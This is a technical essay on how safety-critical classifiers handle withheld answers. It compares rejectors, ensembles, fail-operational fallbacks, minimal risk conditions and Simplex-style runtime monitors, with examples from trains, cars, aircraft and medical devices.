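*Weighted voting* gives some classifiers more influence and withholds when no answer receives enough total weight. It takes about as much computation as plain voting. The designer can fix the weights in advance, for instance at 1 − ε<sub>w</sub>, or use each classifier's trust score for the current input. Trust scores give the most influence to an overconfident classifier, so they can make a confident error harder to catch. Fixed weights avoid this but may barely change the result of plain voting, since classifiers that let through 2% and 10% of errors would get weights of 0.98 and 0.90. The required total should include the weight of classifiers that withhold, for the same reason that n should stay fixed.

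*Stacking* replaces the vote with another classifier, which learns from examples how to combine the others. Its 2n inputs are the output and trust score of each of the n members, and the system withholds an answer when the result is too doubtful. Stacking adds a further delay because the last classifier cannot start until every member has finished. In tests with the classes "normal" and "anomaly", Khokhar and colleagues found that this classifier could learn to treat withheld answers as a sign of an anomaly and deliver "anomaly" instead of an omission. This can raise accuracy, but it also removes omissions that the rest of the system could have reacted to. Stacking cannot recognize patterns of answers and omissions that were absent from its training examples.

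### Do the classifiers fail together?

Combining classifiers is worth the cost only if they fail on different inputs. Khokhar and colleagues use three measures, given here for two classifiers tested on the same inputs:

- *Disagreement* is the share of inputs on which their outputs differ.
- *Double fault* is the share that both classifiers get wrong.
- *Double reject* is the share on which both withhold.

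Their advice is to look for high disagreement and low double fault. High disagreement has a price, though. With two classes and no withheld answers, exactly one classifier is wrong whenever the two disagree, so

error rate of A + error rate of B = disagreement + 2 × double fault

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 images disagree on 80 images if they share 10 errors, and on 20 if they share 40. A system that requires both to agree withholds 80 answers and lets 10 errors through in the first case, and withholds 20 answers and lets 40 errors through in the second. Every disagreement is an omission (a withheld answer), so a designer who only maximised disagreement could end up with two inaccurate classifiers. In recovery blocks, the rate of double reject, where both classifiers' answers are rejected, matters more than disagreement because with two classifiers it equals the omission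 rate.

### Writing down "no answer"

An omission is useful only if the next component treats it as one. This is easy to get wrong, as Singh, Verma and colleagues (*Fusion Under Component Failure*, 2026) found when they built a system to judge whether images are AI-generated. Three detectors produce five scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means "certainly AI-generated", and a stacked classifier combines them. In an early version, a detector that could not read a file returned 0.0, which means "certainly real", so each failure to read a file counted as strong evidence that the image was genuine.

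The team then adopted three rules. A detector that fails must return a special "missing" value, never 0.0. The system must treat any score that is not a finite number as a failure and record it. If all five scores are missing, the system must raise an error and give no verdict. The team added the second rule after a fault in the software for Apple's graphics processors made three of the five scores "not a number". The system had presented a verdict based on the other two scores as if all five supported it.

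These rules defined a safe state only for when every detector failed to return a score. With one to four scores missing, the system still gave a verdict, marked with a warning. Singh and colleagues tested this with a single-pixel image, for which four of the five scores were missing. The remaining score was 0.019, close to "certainly real", but the system put the probability that the image was AI-generated at 0.9985. This happened because the stacked classifier's decision trees send a missing value down a default branch, and nobody had fitted those branches to data with missing scores. When all five scores were missing, the trees produced 0.9995. The classifier was treating missing scores as evidence that an image was AI-generated, as strong as the evidence from a score of 0.0 that an image was real.

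Singh and colleagues recommend a fixed rule, outside the learned part, that withholds a verdict unless at least two different kinds of detector have reported. The rule counts kinds of detector because three of the five scores come from versions of the same model, which share a processing step and therefore all failed to return a score at the same time. Those three could also have decided the verdict by themselves under a three-out-of-five vote. The rule correctly withholds a verdict on the single-pixel image.

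None of these detectors withholds an answer because of uncertainty, so the missing scores were all faults. The 2,080 normal test images produced no missing scores, so the team had to use 14 deliberately awkward files to cause them. The study therefore shows how badly a system can misinterpret a missing score, but not how often that happens.

In a control loop, a "missing" value can be dangerous even without a learned component. In most programming languages, a greater-than or less-than comparison with "not a number" is false. If the probability of an obstacle is "not a number", a controller programmed to brake when it is above 0.5 will not brake, while one programmed to run only when it is below 0.5 will. It is safer to send a separate status field with every message and have the controller read it before the value. The status can also give the reason for an omission, which matters because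 the next image after a doubtful one may well be clear, but a broken camera will not recover by itself.

### Learning when to withhold

Most of the nine designs add a rejector to a classifier that engineers have already trained. Another approach, selective training, teaches a network to classify and to withhold at the same time. The best-known early example is SelectiveNet, which Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv published in 2019. For each training input i, the network produces an answer and a selection value g<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, where a low value means "withhold". If ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the penalty for how wrong the answer is, training tries to minimise

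Σ g<sub>i</sub> ℓ<sub>i</sub> / Σ g<sub>i</sub> + λ × max(0, c − ḡ)²

The left-hand term is the average penalty on the answers that the network delivers, so the network can reduce it by withholding the answers it gets wrong. With this term alone, the network could achieve a low penalty by answering only a few very easy inputs. The right-hand term therefore adds a penalty when the average selection value, ḡ, falls below a target share c, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. SelectiveNet also has an extra output trained on every input, so that the network still learns from the hard ones.

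Like the other methods that fix the share of answers, SelectiveNet sets no limit on errors. Training the rejector is also difficult because a large network often ends up making almost no errors on its training data, which leaves few examples of answers to withhold.

Some later methods dropped the separate selection value and gave the network an extra class that means "no answer". In 2023, Leo Feng and colleagues reported in *Towards Better Selective Classification* that the advantage of these jointly trained methods came from better classifiers, not from their learned mechanisms for withholding an answer. They recommended keeping the training method but using the classifier's own output to decide when to withhold.

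The method in Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) leaves training unchanged. It saves copies of the network at several points during training and runs all of them on each new input. If the copies disagree, the system withholds the answer. This avoids training several separate networks, but in a control loop each saved copy adds a calculation to every cycle.

Rabanser also explains why calibration alone cannot make a good rejector. Suppose a false "track clear" has a confidence of 0.95 and a true one has 0.90. Calibration might lower these to 0.80 and 0.70, which could be more accurate on average, but the false answer still ranks higher. Any cut-off that withholds the false answer will also withhold the true one. The designer needs a measure that ranks the answers better.

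A learned rejector can also be abused. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide its errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. Testing accuracy alone would not reveal this, so he proposes auditing the model's calibration and using cryptographic proofs to verify how it computed its answers.

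## The case for systems that keep working when an answer is missing

All nine designs for a fail-controlled classifier stop at "no answer", and something else in the system must then deal with the obstacle, the runway or the patient. Engineers who favour fail-operational design begin their argument with this point. When a classifier withholds a doubtful "track clear", any obstacle is still on the rails, and the rest of the system has to respond with less information. Withholding the answer helps if the system has a good substitute for it. Without a substitute, the control loop gains nothing and loses an answer that might have been right.

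Omissions also tend to come in fog, in glare and in scenes unlike the training data, where a backup camera or a human driver performs worse too. A fallback that works in a test on a clear day may therefore fail more often when a real omission triggers it.

A little algebra shows how good the fallback has to be. Suppose a wrong answer that reaches the controller causes an accident with probability h, and an omission causes one with probability q, because the fallback fails. Without a rejector, the risk per decision is h × ε. With one, it is h × ε<sub>w</sub> + q × φ. Since ε − ε<sub>w</sub> = φ<sub>m</sub>, the rejector reduces the risk only if

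q < h × φ<sub>m</sub> / φ

The fraction on the right is the rejector's precision, which was 56% for the invented classifier because 100 of its 180 omissions were justified. If only one wrong answer in 100 leads to an accident, because later images usually correct it in time, the rejector reduces risk only when the fallback fails on fewer than 1 in 180 omissions. A train can meet that limit by braking, but an aircraft with nothing to replace its camera probably cannot, so the rejector would probably increase its risk.

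### What a missing answer can trigger

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) states that a system needs fail-operational behaviour when switching it off does not immediately lead to a safe state. Control loops differ a great deal in whether they meet this criterion.

| Loop | Fallback | How long the fallback stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Train on open track | Brake to a standstill | Usually hours |
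| Slow shuttle | Stop, then creep out of the way | Depends on where it stands |
| Car on a motorway | Driver takes over, or the car pulls over | Long on the shoulder; a stop in lane is dangerous at once |
| Aircraft in flight | Second guidance system, or climb away and retry | Until touchdown, or until fuel runs low |
| Insulin pump | Preset dose | Hours, or longer if the patient tests their blood |
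| Defibrillator | Chest compressions, then a new analysis | Minutes |

A train on open track comes closest to having a safe state that always works, because once it stops, signals hold back the trains behind it. The main exception is a fire in a tunnel, where stopping traps passengers in smoke. European rules require passenger trains built for long tunnels to be able to keep running for 15 minutes with a fire on board. A camera system that stopped such a train whenever smoke blocked its view would prevent it from driving out of the tunnel.

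A slow shuttle can stop within a few metres, but it then stands among other road users. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas and on predefined routes. Under its original text, an operator on board or at a remote desk may ask a vehicle that has stopped in a bad place to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever capability it has left. The operator may not drive, so the vehicle still needs enough working perception for that short trip.

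Stopping on a motorway can create a hazard. The UK government's *revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of alks against those tests* describes a vehicle that stops in its lane as a risk to vehicles approaching from behind. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, makes the driver the first fallback. The car prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. It carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre" by itself only if the driver does not respond or a severe failure occurs. The car has to steer and keep its distance throughout, which requires perception. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a mandatory Chinese standard of July 2026 that requires a stop at the roadside, or at least within the current lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

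An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and its alternatives change along the way. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues consider a neural network that uses a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway. While the aircraft is still far away, the dangerous error is to mistake a highway for the runway. A missing answer is tolerable at that stage because the crew can climb away and try again, but fuel limits how often they can do so. International rules have airliners plan to land with about 30 minutes of fuel in reserve. As the aircraft gets closer, the crew has less and less time to abandon the landing, and the dangerous error becomes missing an obstacle on the runway. Forsberg and colleagues suggest loading a different version of the network for this phase.

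Certification rules for automatic landing have long made a similar distinction. After a fault, a *fail-passive* system disconnects without disturbing the flight path and leaves the landing to the pilot, which is effectively an omission. A *fail-operational* system must complete the landing with its remaining parts if the fault occurs below a set height, typically 100 or 200 feet. Those parts have to work for only about a minute, but nothing else can replace them in that time.

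An automated insulin pump adjusts its dose to readings from a glucose sensor, and it can return to a preset rate if the readings stop. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G delivers insulin at a fixed rate for up to 90 minutes, then goes back to the rate programmed for the patient. People managed with preset rates for decades before pumps became automatic, so patients can stay on this fallback as long as they test their blood sugar by other means. Stopping the pump is safe only briefly, since a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. The preset rate also carries a risk, because it continues even if the patient's blood sugar is already falling.

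An external defibrillator classifies heart rhythms by whether they call for a shock. In ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood, the patient's chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% with each minute without treatment. If the device does not advise a shock, it falls back on the rescuer, prompting them to give chest compressions, and analyses the rhythm again about two minutes later. An implanted defibrillator has to work without a rescuer. Some models can withhold a shock when a fast rhythm may have a less dangerous cause, but if the rhythm persists until a timer runs out, the device treats it anyway.

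### Ways to bridge the gap

The preferred remedy is a second channel of a different kind, so that the same fog or gap in the training data does not make both withhold an answer. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes this for a car's perception. When a monitor detects that a learned perception model is inconsistent, it raises a flag that removes the model from the vote. A fallback path that uses no machine learning backs up the learned models.

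Forsberg and colleagues combine an ordinary camera with two kinds of infrared camera, because no single type copes with snow, fog and heavy rain. Their design merges the images before one neural network processes them, so the extra cameras offer no protection against an error in the network. To guard against such errors, they add a monitor that uses no neural network and looks for the outline of the runway in perspective, and a separate redundant system. They expect a real implementation to be extremely difficult, which is evidence of how much a second channel demands. They have built only a small part of the design, so their work does not yet show how well such a channel performs.

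To switch channels, the controller needs an omission signal that identifies which channel withheld its answer. The two channels must also withhold on different inputs. Khokhar and colleagues use "double reject" to measure how often both withhold on the same input. Suppose a camera withholds on 18% of inputs and a radar on 5%. Both will withhold on 0.9% of inputs if their omissions are independent, but that figure can approach 5% if fog causes most of the omissions.

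A *degraded mode* keeps the function going at lower performance, as when a train that has lost a sensor slows down enough to stop within the range of the remaining one. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, call this "fail-degraded" and reserve "fail-operational" for full performance, although many engineers use "fail-operational" for both. Stolte and colleagues apply these labels to particular combinations of faults, so calling a whole car fail-operational means little without a list of those faults. A car might drive normally without one camera, slow down without two, and have no safe response to a total loss of power.

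To run in a degraded mode, a controller needs more information than a bare "no answer". It has to know what is missing, for instance only the view beyond 50 metres, and what still works. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that the equipment a vehicle needs after a fault may depend on whether it has to keep driving or only has to come to a stop. A monitor that tracks visibility can also help by slowing the vehicle before the classifier starts to withhold answers.

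During a short gap, the controller can keep using the last answer, but it must track that answer's age and stop using it after a fixed time. This can prolong errors: if the last answer was a false "track clear", the controller acts on it for longer. The last answer before a gap also deserves less trust than most, because its image was probably almost as hard to classify as the one for which the classifier withheld an answer.

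Stolte and colleagues describe a driverless car whose normal driving system plans both the path for the car to follow and an emergency path with a maximum speed for each part. A separate emergency stop system, called Safe Halt, stores the emergency path. If the normal system stops producing output, Safe Halt already has a route for bringing the car to a standstill.

### The minimal risk condition

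In driving automation, such a route ends in a *minimal risk condition*, which the European Commission's regulation defined as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets two formal requirements for getting there. The vehicle must reach a minimal-risk state in finite time, and it must respect the safety constraints at every moment on the way. The second is harder because the manoeuvre can itself cause a collision when other road users do not behave as the planner assumes.

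In "minimal risk condition", "minimal" means the lowest risk achievable, which may still be high. According to Stolte and colleagues, a draft of the standard ISO 21448 equated this condition with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished the two. Stolte and colleagues agree with the report, since a vehicle can reach its minimal risk condition and still pose an unacceptable risk. That risk depends partly on the surrounding traffic. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, object that the concept assumes surroundings that can adapt to a stationary vehicle, and they collect street incidents in which that assumption failed.

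Regulators have left the matter fairly open. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a global regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Its drafters used the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (ADS means automated driving system) gives four examples of where a vehicle might end up: stopped in its lane, stopped on the shoulder, off the highway, or in the nearest parking spot. A car can stop in its lane with little more than its brakes, but reaching a parking spot takes almost everything that normal driving does. SAE, an engineering society, noted in its comment on the draft, *ADS* (2026), that manufacturers would not have to report a stop in an unsafe location, and that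 the draft did not define what makes a location unsafe.

The omission signal therefore has to help the controller choose among these endings. A car that has lost its view of distant traffic may still be able to find the shoulder, while one that has lost all its cameras may have to stop where it is. The signal also has to reach something that can start the manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) defines the initiator as a system that can bring about the condition. A remote operator does not qualify if the fault is a broken radio link, so the vehicle has to be able to start the manoeuvre itself. For failures such as a loss of power, *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) relies on brakes that are closed by default and, like the air brakes on a train, engage without receiving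 a message.

### Why a fallback needs omissions

Supporters of withholding can reply that a fallback is useless if nothing triggers it. An example from Stolte and colleagues makes the point well, although it concerns steering and not perception. In a car without a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, two electric motors, A and B, push the same steering rack, and their torques add up:

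τ = τ<sub>A</sub> + τ<sub>B</sub>

If motor A develops a fault, a built-in mechanism sets its torque to zero. Motor B then steers alone, at full performance if it is strong enough and at reduced performance otherwise. The steering keeps working because the faulty motor applies no torque. If motor A instead pushed with full force in the wrong direction, an equally strong motor B could at best cancel it out, and the car would not steer.

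If a camera and a radar disagree about an obstacle, the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. If the camera withholds its answer instead, the controller can use the radar's. For the same reason, Powell's groups of computers can be smaller if their members fail only by crashing.

With three channels, a two-out-of-three vote gives the right answer when two are right, even if the third is confidently wrong and doesn't detect its error. The reply is therefore slightly too strong if it means that every fallback needs a declared omission. Omissions reduce the number of channels that redundancy requires, and they are indispensable mainly in systems with only one or two channels.

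The two schools now largely agree that a component should be able to withhold an answer. A fail-controlled classifier can be part of a fail-operational system, and often should be. They still differ over where to focus effort, which depends on how many accidents each kind of failure causes. Take the invented classifier again, with 20 residual misclassifications and 180 omissions in 1,000 decisions, and assume that one misclassification in 100 and every fallback failure cause an accident. The misclassifications then cause 0.2 accidents per 1,000 decisions. If the fallback fails on one omission in 10, the omissions cause 18, and improving the rejector's recall is close to pointless until the fallback is better. If the fallback fails on one in 1,000, the omissions cause 0.18, and further work on the fallback cannot reduce the larger share, which comes from misclassifications.

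Some control loops have no fallback to improve. When the timer in an implanted defibrillator runs out, the device has no second channel to check and cannot safely wait, so it has to shock or not shock based on the evidence it has. Its designers had to decide in advance which it would do if the classifier gave no answer.

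## The case for putting the safety guarantee outside the classifier

In a fail-controlled classifier, the fallback starts only when the rejector triggers it, and the rejector usually draws on the same evidence as the classifier. If the training images contain no cows lying down, the classifier may label a lying cow "track clear" with high confidence, and a rejector fitted to the same images was given no example of that mistake.

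A third group of engineers therefore wants a system that stays safe even when both the classifier and the rejector are wrong. They add a part that is simpler than the classifier, or at least independent of it, to limit the harm any answer can cause. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) treat AI components as untrustworthy by definition.

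### Judging a command by where it leads

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explains the idea with a sorting program. Engineers have proved a slow program correct but cannot prove a fast one correct. They can still use the fast one if a small verified module allows it only to rearrange the items, then checks that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha (2008) notes in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it would be correct even if a person did the fast sorting.

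It is easy to check whether a list is in order, but nobody has a comparable check for "track clear". Sha concedes that it may be impossible to tell whether a controller's command is correct, so he proposes checking the state the command would lead to. A command of unknown quality is safe to carry out if a simple, trusted controller could still recover from that state.

The *Simplex architecture*, which Sha and colleagues first proposed in 1994 and Sha set out more generally in 2001, has three parts. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and a monitor switches between them. Before the system runs, engineers work out the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the backup can bring the machine to rest or to its set point without breaking any limit. In each cycle, the monitor checks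 whether the untrusted controller's command would keep the machine inside that region. If it would not, the backup takes over.

The monitor has to switch at the edge of the recovery region and not at the edge of danger. Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha's 2001 article, compare the wrong rule to stopping a car just before it hits the wall. For a train that must stop before a buffer at the end of the line, the rule can be written out. Let d be the distance to the buffer, v the speed, a the deceleration under braking and T the length of a cycle. Leaving aside any acceleration during the cycle and the time the brakes take to engage, the untrusted controller may keep control for another cycle if

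d − vT > v² / 2a

At 20 metres a second, with a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, the train needs 250 metres to stop. At ten cycles a second, it covers 2 metres in each cycle. The backup must therefore take over at 252 metres, whatever the classifier outputs.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that have been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the states that the secondary controller can stabilise. Engineers now often call such schemes *runtime assurance*. *Runtime Assurance With Stability Regulation*, by Kurtoglu, Yucelen and colleagues, describes this as a supervisory method that allows a complex control law until it detects a violation. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*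 (2026) reports that autonomous systems often use Simplex, sometimes with a learned primary controller.

### A pendulum and a rover

The guarantee holds only if faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, and both run on time. To meet these conditions, Nesti and colleagues split one computer into two isolated domains. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, gives each domain its own processors and memory. The neural network runs under Linux in the "rich" domain. The monitor, the backup and the connection to the motors are in the "safe" domain, so the network can reach the motors only through that domain.

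Their first test was a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm that has to keep it upright. Sensors measure the angles of the arm and the pole, and these angles and their rates of change form the state x. The monitor uses x to compute an instability index, x<sup>T</sup>Px, where the matrix P describes an ellipsoid inside the backup's estimated recovery region. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network gets control back once the index has fallen to 0.1, so that the two do not alternate rapidly. In a recorded run, someone pushed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability, so the monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pole.

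A control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 measurements, the trip to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, which leaves almost no margin in the worst case. A slower reply would not necessarily be dangerous, because the monitor also checks that the network's messages are fresh. A more serious gap is that the monitor checks the present state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left out the prediction because it would take extra time, their ellipsoid is a cautious estimate, and the problem never arose in their tests. The pendulum tests are therefore good evidence that the switching works, but not that it always happens in time.

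In the second test, a small rover with a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, drove along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. As the rover neared a wall or an obstacle, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. This prevented a collision when the rover headed for an obstacle at its top speed of about 3 metres a second. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond LiDAR cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the backup slowed the rover near the walls, and it still finished the course.

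Neither test involved a classifier that mattered for safety. The rover's network steered using LiDAR distances, and the rover used its camera only to find a QR code at the end of the corridor. Three of the seven authors also report holding equity in the firm that makes the hypervisor, which gives them a financial interest in the results.

Nesti and colleagues also review the kinds of monitor available to designers.

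| Monitor | What it checks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stability region | Can the backup still recover from this state? | Needs a simple machine and a simple backup |
| Reachability analysis | Which states could the machine reach from here? | Heavy computation, especially with many variables |
| Safety envelope | Are speed, position and distances within set limits? | Engineers may have to find the limits by trial |
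| Monitor on the network | Is the network uncertain, or its input unfamiliar or tampered with? | Shares the weaknesses of a rejector |

The pendulum used the first kind and the rover the third. The first three kinds all depend on a description of the machine that can go out of date, for instance when a motor weakens. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds a monitor for uncertainty that can also trigger the switch, so that the design copes with some physical failures as well as software faults.

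### Correcting an answer by rule

An outside rule can also act directly on the classifier's answer. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues apply such rules to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021). The system's networks take distances, angles and speeds and score five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Experts had written ten safety properties for these networks. One is that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Networks trained in the ordinary way broke some of the properties.

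Leino and colleagues add a final layer that checks the network's scores against the rules. If the scores break a rule, the layer reorders them to comply, preserving as much of the original ranking as it can. They prove that the output obeys the rules whenever all the rules can be met at once, and that the layer keeps the network's top answer whenever the rules permit it. The layer withholds an answer only where the rules contradict one another. They chose to correct scores rather than withhold answers because, for a real-time unmanned system, "aborting the computation is not acceptable", which is the same objection to omissions that applies to fail-operational systems. On three benchmarks, the layer added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds.

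The proof shows only that the output follows the rules, and an output can follow them and still be wrong. The rule about an approaching aircraft excludes only one of the five possible pieces of advice. If the network ranked "weak left" second, the layer may select it even when only a strong right turn would avoid the collision. The autopilot then receives a wrong answer with nothing to mark it as wrong. A designer could reduce this risk by having the layer report each correction, so that the rest of the system can at least detect that the network broke a rule.

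Such rules also need a condition that a computer can evaluate on the input. "Another aircraft is within 1,800 feet and directly ahead" is a simple test on numbers. Nobody can write "a cow is on the rails" as a test on pixels, which is why the task needs a classifier. For images, Leino and colleagues suggest a consistency rule. When a program averages several classifications, its final choice must belong to the same broad group as at least one of the individual top answers. A program can satisfy this rule even when all of its answers are wrong.

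### Where does the monitor get its distance?

The train's braking rule has the same weakness. When d is the distance to a buffer, it can come from a map and a wheel sensor, so a false "track clear" can't make the train hit the buffer. When the danger is a cow, the system has to detect the cow before it can measure d. If it relies on the camera's classifier for this and the classifier misses the cow, the monitor will use the distance to the buffer, perhaps 3 kilometres, and let the train continue. The proof still holds, but it only shows that the backup can stop the train before it reaches the buffer.

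The rover avoided this problem because its monitor used LiDAR and ignored the camera. Nesti and colleagues argue that LiDAR measures distance directly and that certified versions are available that don't need machine learning. The monitor could treat anything solid as an obstacle because the corridor was empty, but a railway line has masts, platforms, bushes and trains on the next track. With the deceleration assumed above, a train travelling at 120 km/h needs almost 700 metres to stop, and a monitor that braked for every solid object within that range would hardly let the train move. To ignore harmless objects, the monitor would have to identify which ones are on the train's own track, which is itself a perception task. Even in the corridor, Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones narrow because wider ones would have caused many needless stops.

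A monitor avoids more of the classifier's problem when its own task can be simpler. Detecting whether anything solid is on the next 50 metres of track is easier than identifying the object, and at low speed detection may be enough. But a distance sensor cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one, so it cannot check that classification. An implanted defibrillator is a harder case still, because both shocking and not shocking can kill, and no outside limit on its actions would make a wrong classification harmless.

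### Six chances to see the cow

If the safety component has to perceive its surroundings, designers can have it use a different method from the classifier. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply this approach to unstaffed freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. Their basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and if both give a distance, it uses the shorter one. If the channels disagree for long, it also signals a fault.

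The complete detector combines three such modules, which differ in software and training, with a second voter. The train may run only while all three modules report a clear track, and any disagreement between them makes it brake at once. If the voters work, an obstacle such as a cow goes unnoticed only when all six channels miss it. However, a false alarm in any one of the six can stop the train. The group's risk model covers only scenes with an obstacle or degraded images, so it does not estimate needless stops.

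As with any group of classifiers, the benefit depends on whether the channels fail on different inputs. Gleirscher and colleagues multiply the probabilities of a miss to calculate that the detector meets its safety target, so their result depends on the misses being independent at every step.

Because the channels run on separate hardware, their hardware faults are plausibly independent. Fog affects all the cameras at once, and the group expects at least one channel to detect that its images are useless and stop the train. The design then relies on a rejector again, although it was meant to work without trusting one. For errors in perception, they propose a statistical test that finds the pixels essential to each channel's answer and checks whether the two sets are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. This test seems a poor substitute for counting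 shared errors. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the cow, so related sets don't imply a fault. Detectors that use different pixels can still both miss a cow the same colour as the ballast.

According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, not against faults in design or learning. They would therefore seek certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products.

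### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers tested the assumption that failures are independent long before they applied it to neural networks. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a vote among the programs is supposed to override any one team's mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported that 27 such programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

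Students at two universities had written the programs separately, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million realistic inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. Groups of three, which fail when at least two members fail on the same input, had an average failure rate of 0.00004. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer, but they were still at least 27 times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently. In that case, the rate for groups of three would have been at most about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015.

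When several programs failed on the same input, the cause was often different mistakes in unrelated parts of their code. Some inputs were hard, and programmers mishandled them in different ways. A cow in fog may be similarly hard for any detector.

Algirdas Avizienis, whose taxonomy of failures supplies the terms for this debate, was the leading critic of Knight and Leveson's experiment. He and his former students argued that the programming was casual and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own studies, where failure rates were available, and that a NASA study with 20 programs had confirmed their result.

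One of the critics' objections concerns omissions. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that if two of three programs fail with different wrong answers, the system has not produced a wrong result, because there is no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard any program could be made perfectly reliable by aborting every time. Joseph's argument holds for a train that brakes when its channels disagree. The train is in danger only if they agree on a wrong answer, so a figure that also counts disagreements may overstate its risk. For an aircraft that needs an answer, Knight and Leveson are right that disagreements must count as failures too.

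Neural networks show the same pattern. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) compared networks that read handwritten digits. On 10,000 test images, one network made 42 errors and a variant with different numerical precision made 49. They gave the same wrong answer on 21 images, about 100 times as many as independence would predict. Requiring the two to agree therefore halved the first network's undetected errors but left 46 images without an answer. Replacing the variant with a network of a quite different structure barely helped, since that network repeated 19 of the 42 errors. All the networks learned from the same 60,000 images. The experiment did not include a pair like the Bremen group's, in which one channel uses no learning, and such a pair may well do better.

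Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the failure rates life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently. It would therefore be hard to show how much more reliable several versions are than one.

Separate versions also have to share a budget. In Sha's simple model, as Foo presents it, a program written with effort E works with probability e<sup>−1/E</sup>. Three teams with a third of the effort each write worse programs. Even if their errors are independent, their vote is better than one program given all the effort only when that program would work more than about 96% of the time. Safety-critical software should be well above that level, so the model is a weaker objection to voting than shared errors are. Language models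 may make extra versions cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap generated programs have led people to experiment with many versions again. But programs from one model could easily share its mistakes.

### Using both

Supporters of withholding can reply that a designer can use both a rejector and an external monitor. The pendulum's monitor already responds when the network sends no fresh message. Nesti and colleagues suggest using detectors of manipulated inputs as further triggers. A rejector could be another trigger. It can signal for a lower speed while the cow is still far off, whereas a distance limit reacts only when the train has little room left.

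An outside limit also makes a residual misclassification less harmful, so the rejector can be less strict. The invented classifier makes 120 errors in 1,000 decisions, and its rejector withholds 180 answers and lets 20 errors through. If an error is as bad as 1,000 omissions, never answering is better than using this classifier at all. Suppose a monitor now catches 99 of every 100 errors and stops the train, and each stop counts as one omission. The average error is then as bad as about 11 omissions. Over 1,000 decisions, the total harm equals about 400 omissions with the rejector, compared with 1,320 if the classifier delivers every answer and 1,000 if it delivers none. By Chow's rule, the cut-off for withholding rises from a 0.1% chance of error to about 9%, so the train stops for doubtful images far less often.

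That arithmetic assumes the monitor is as likely to catch the 20 errors that pass the rejector as any others. The classifier made those errors with confidence, perhaps on the obstacles that are hardest to see. If the monitor catches only half of them, each error is on average as bad as about 500 omissions, the total for the 1,000 decisions rises to the equivalent of about 10,000 omissions, and it would again be better never to answer.

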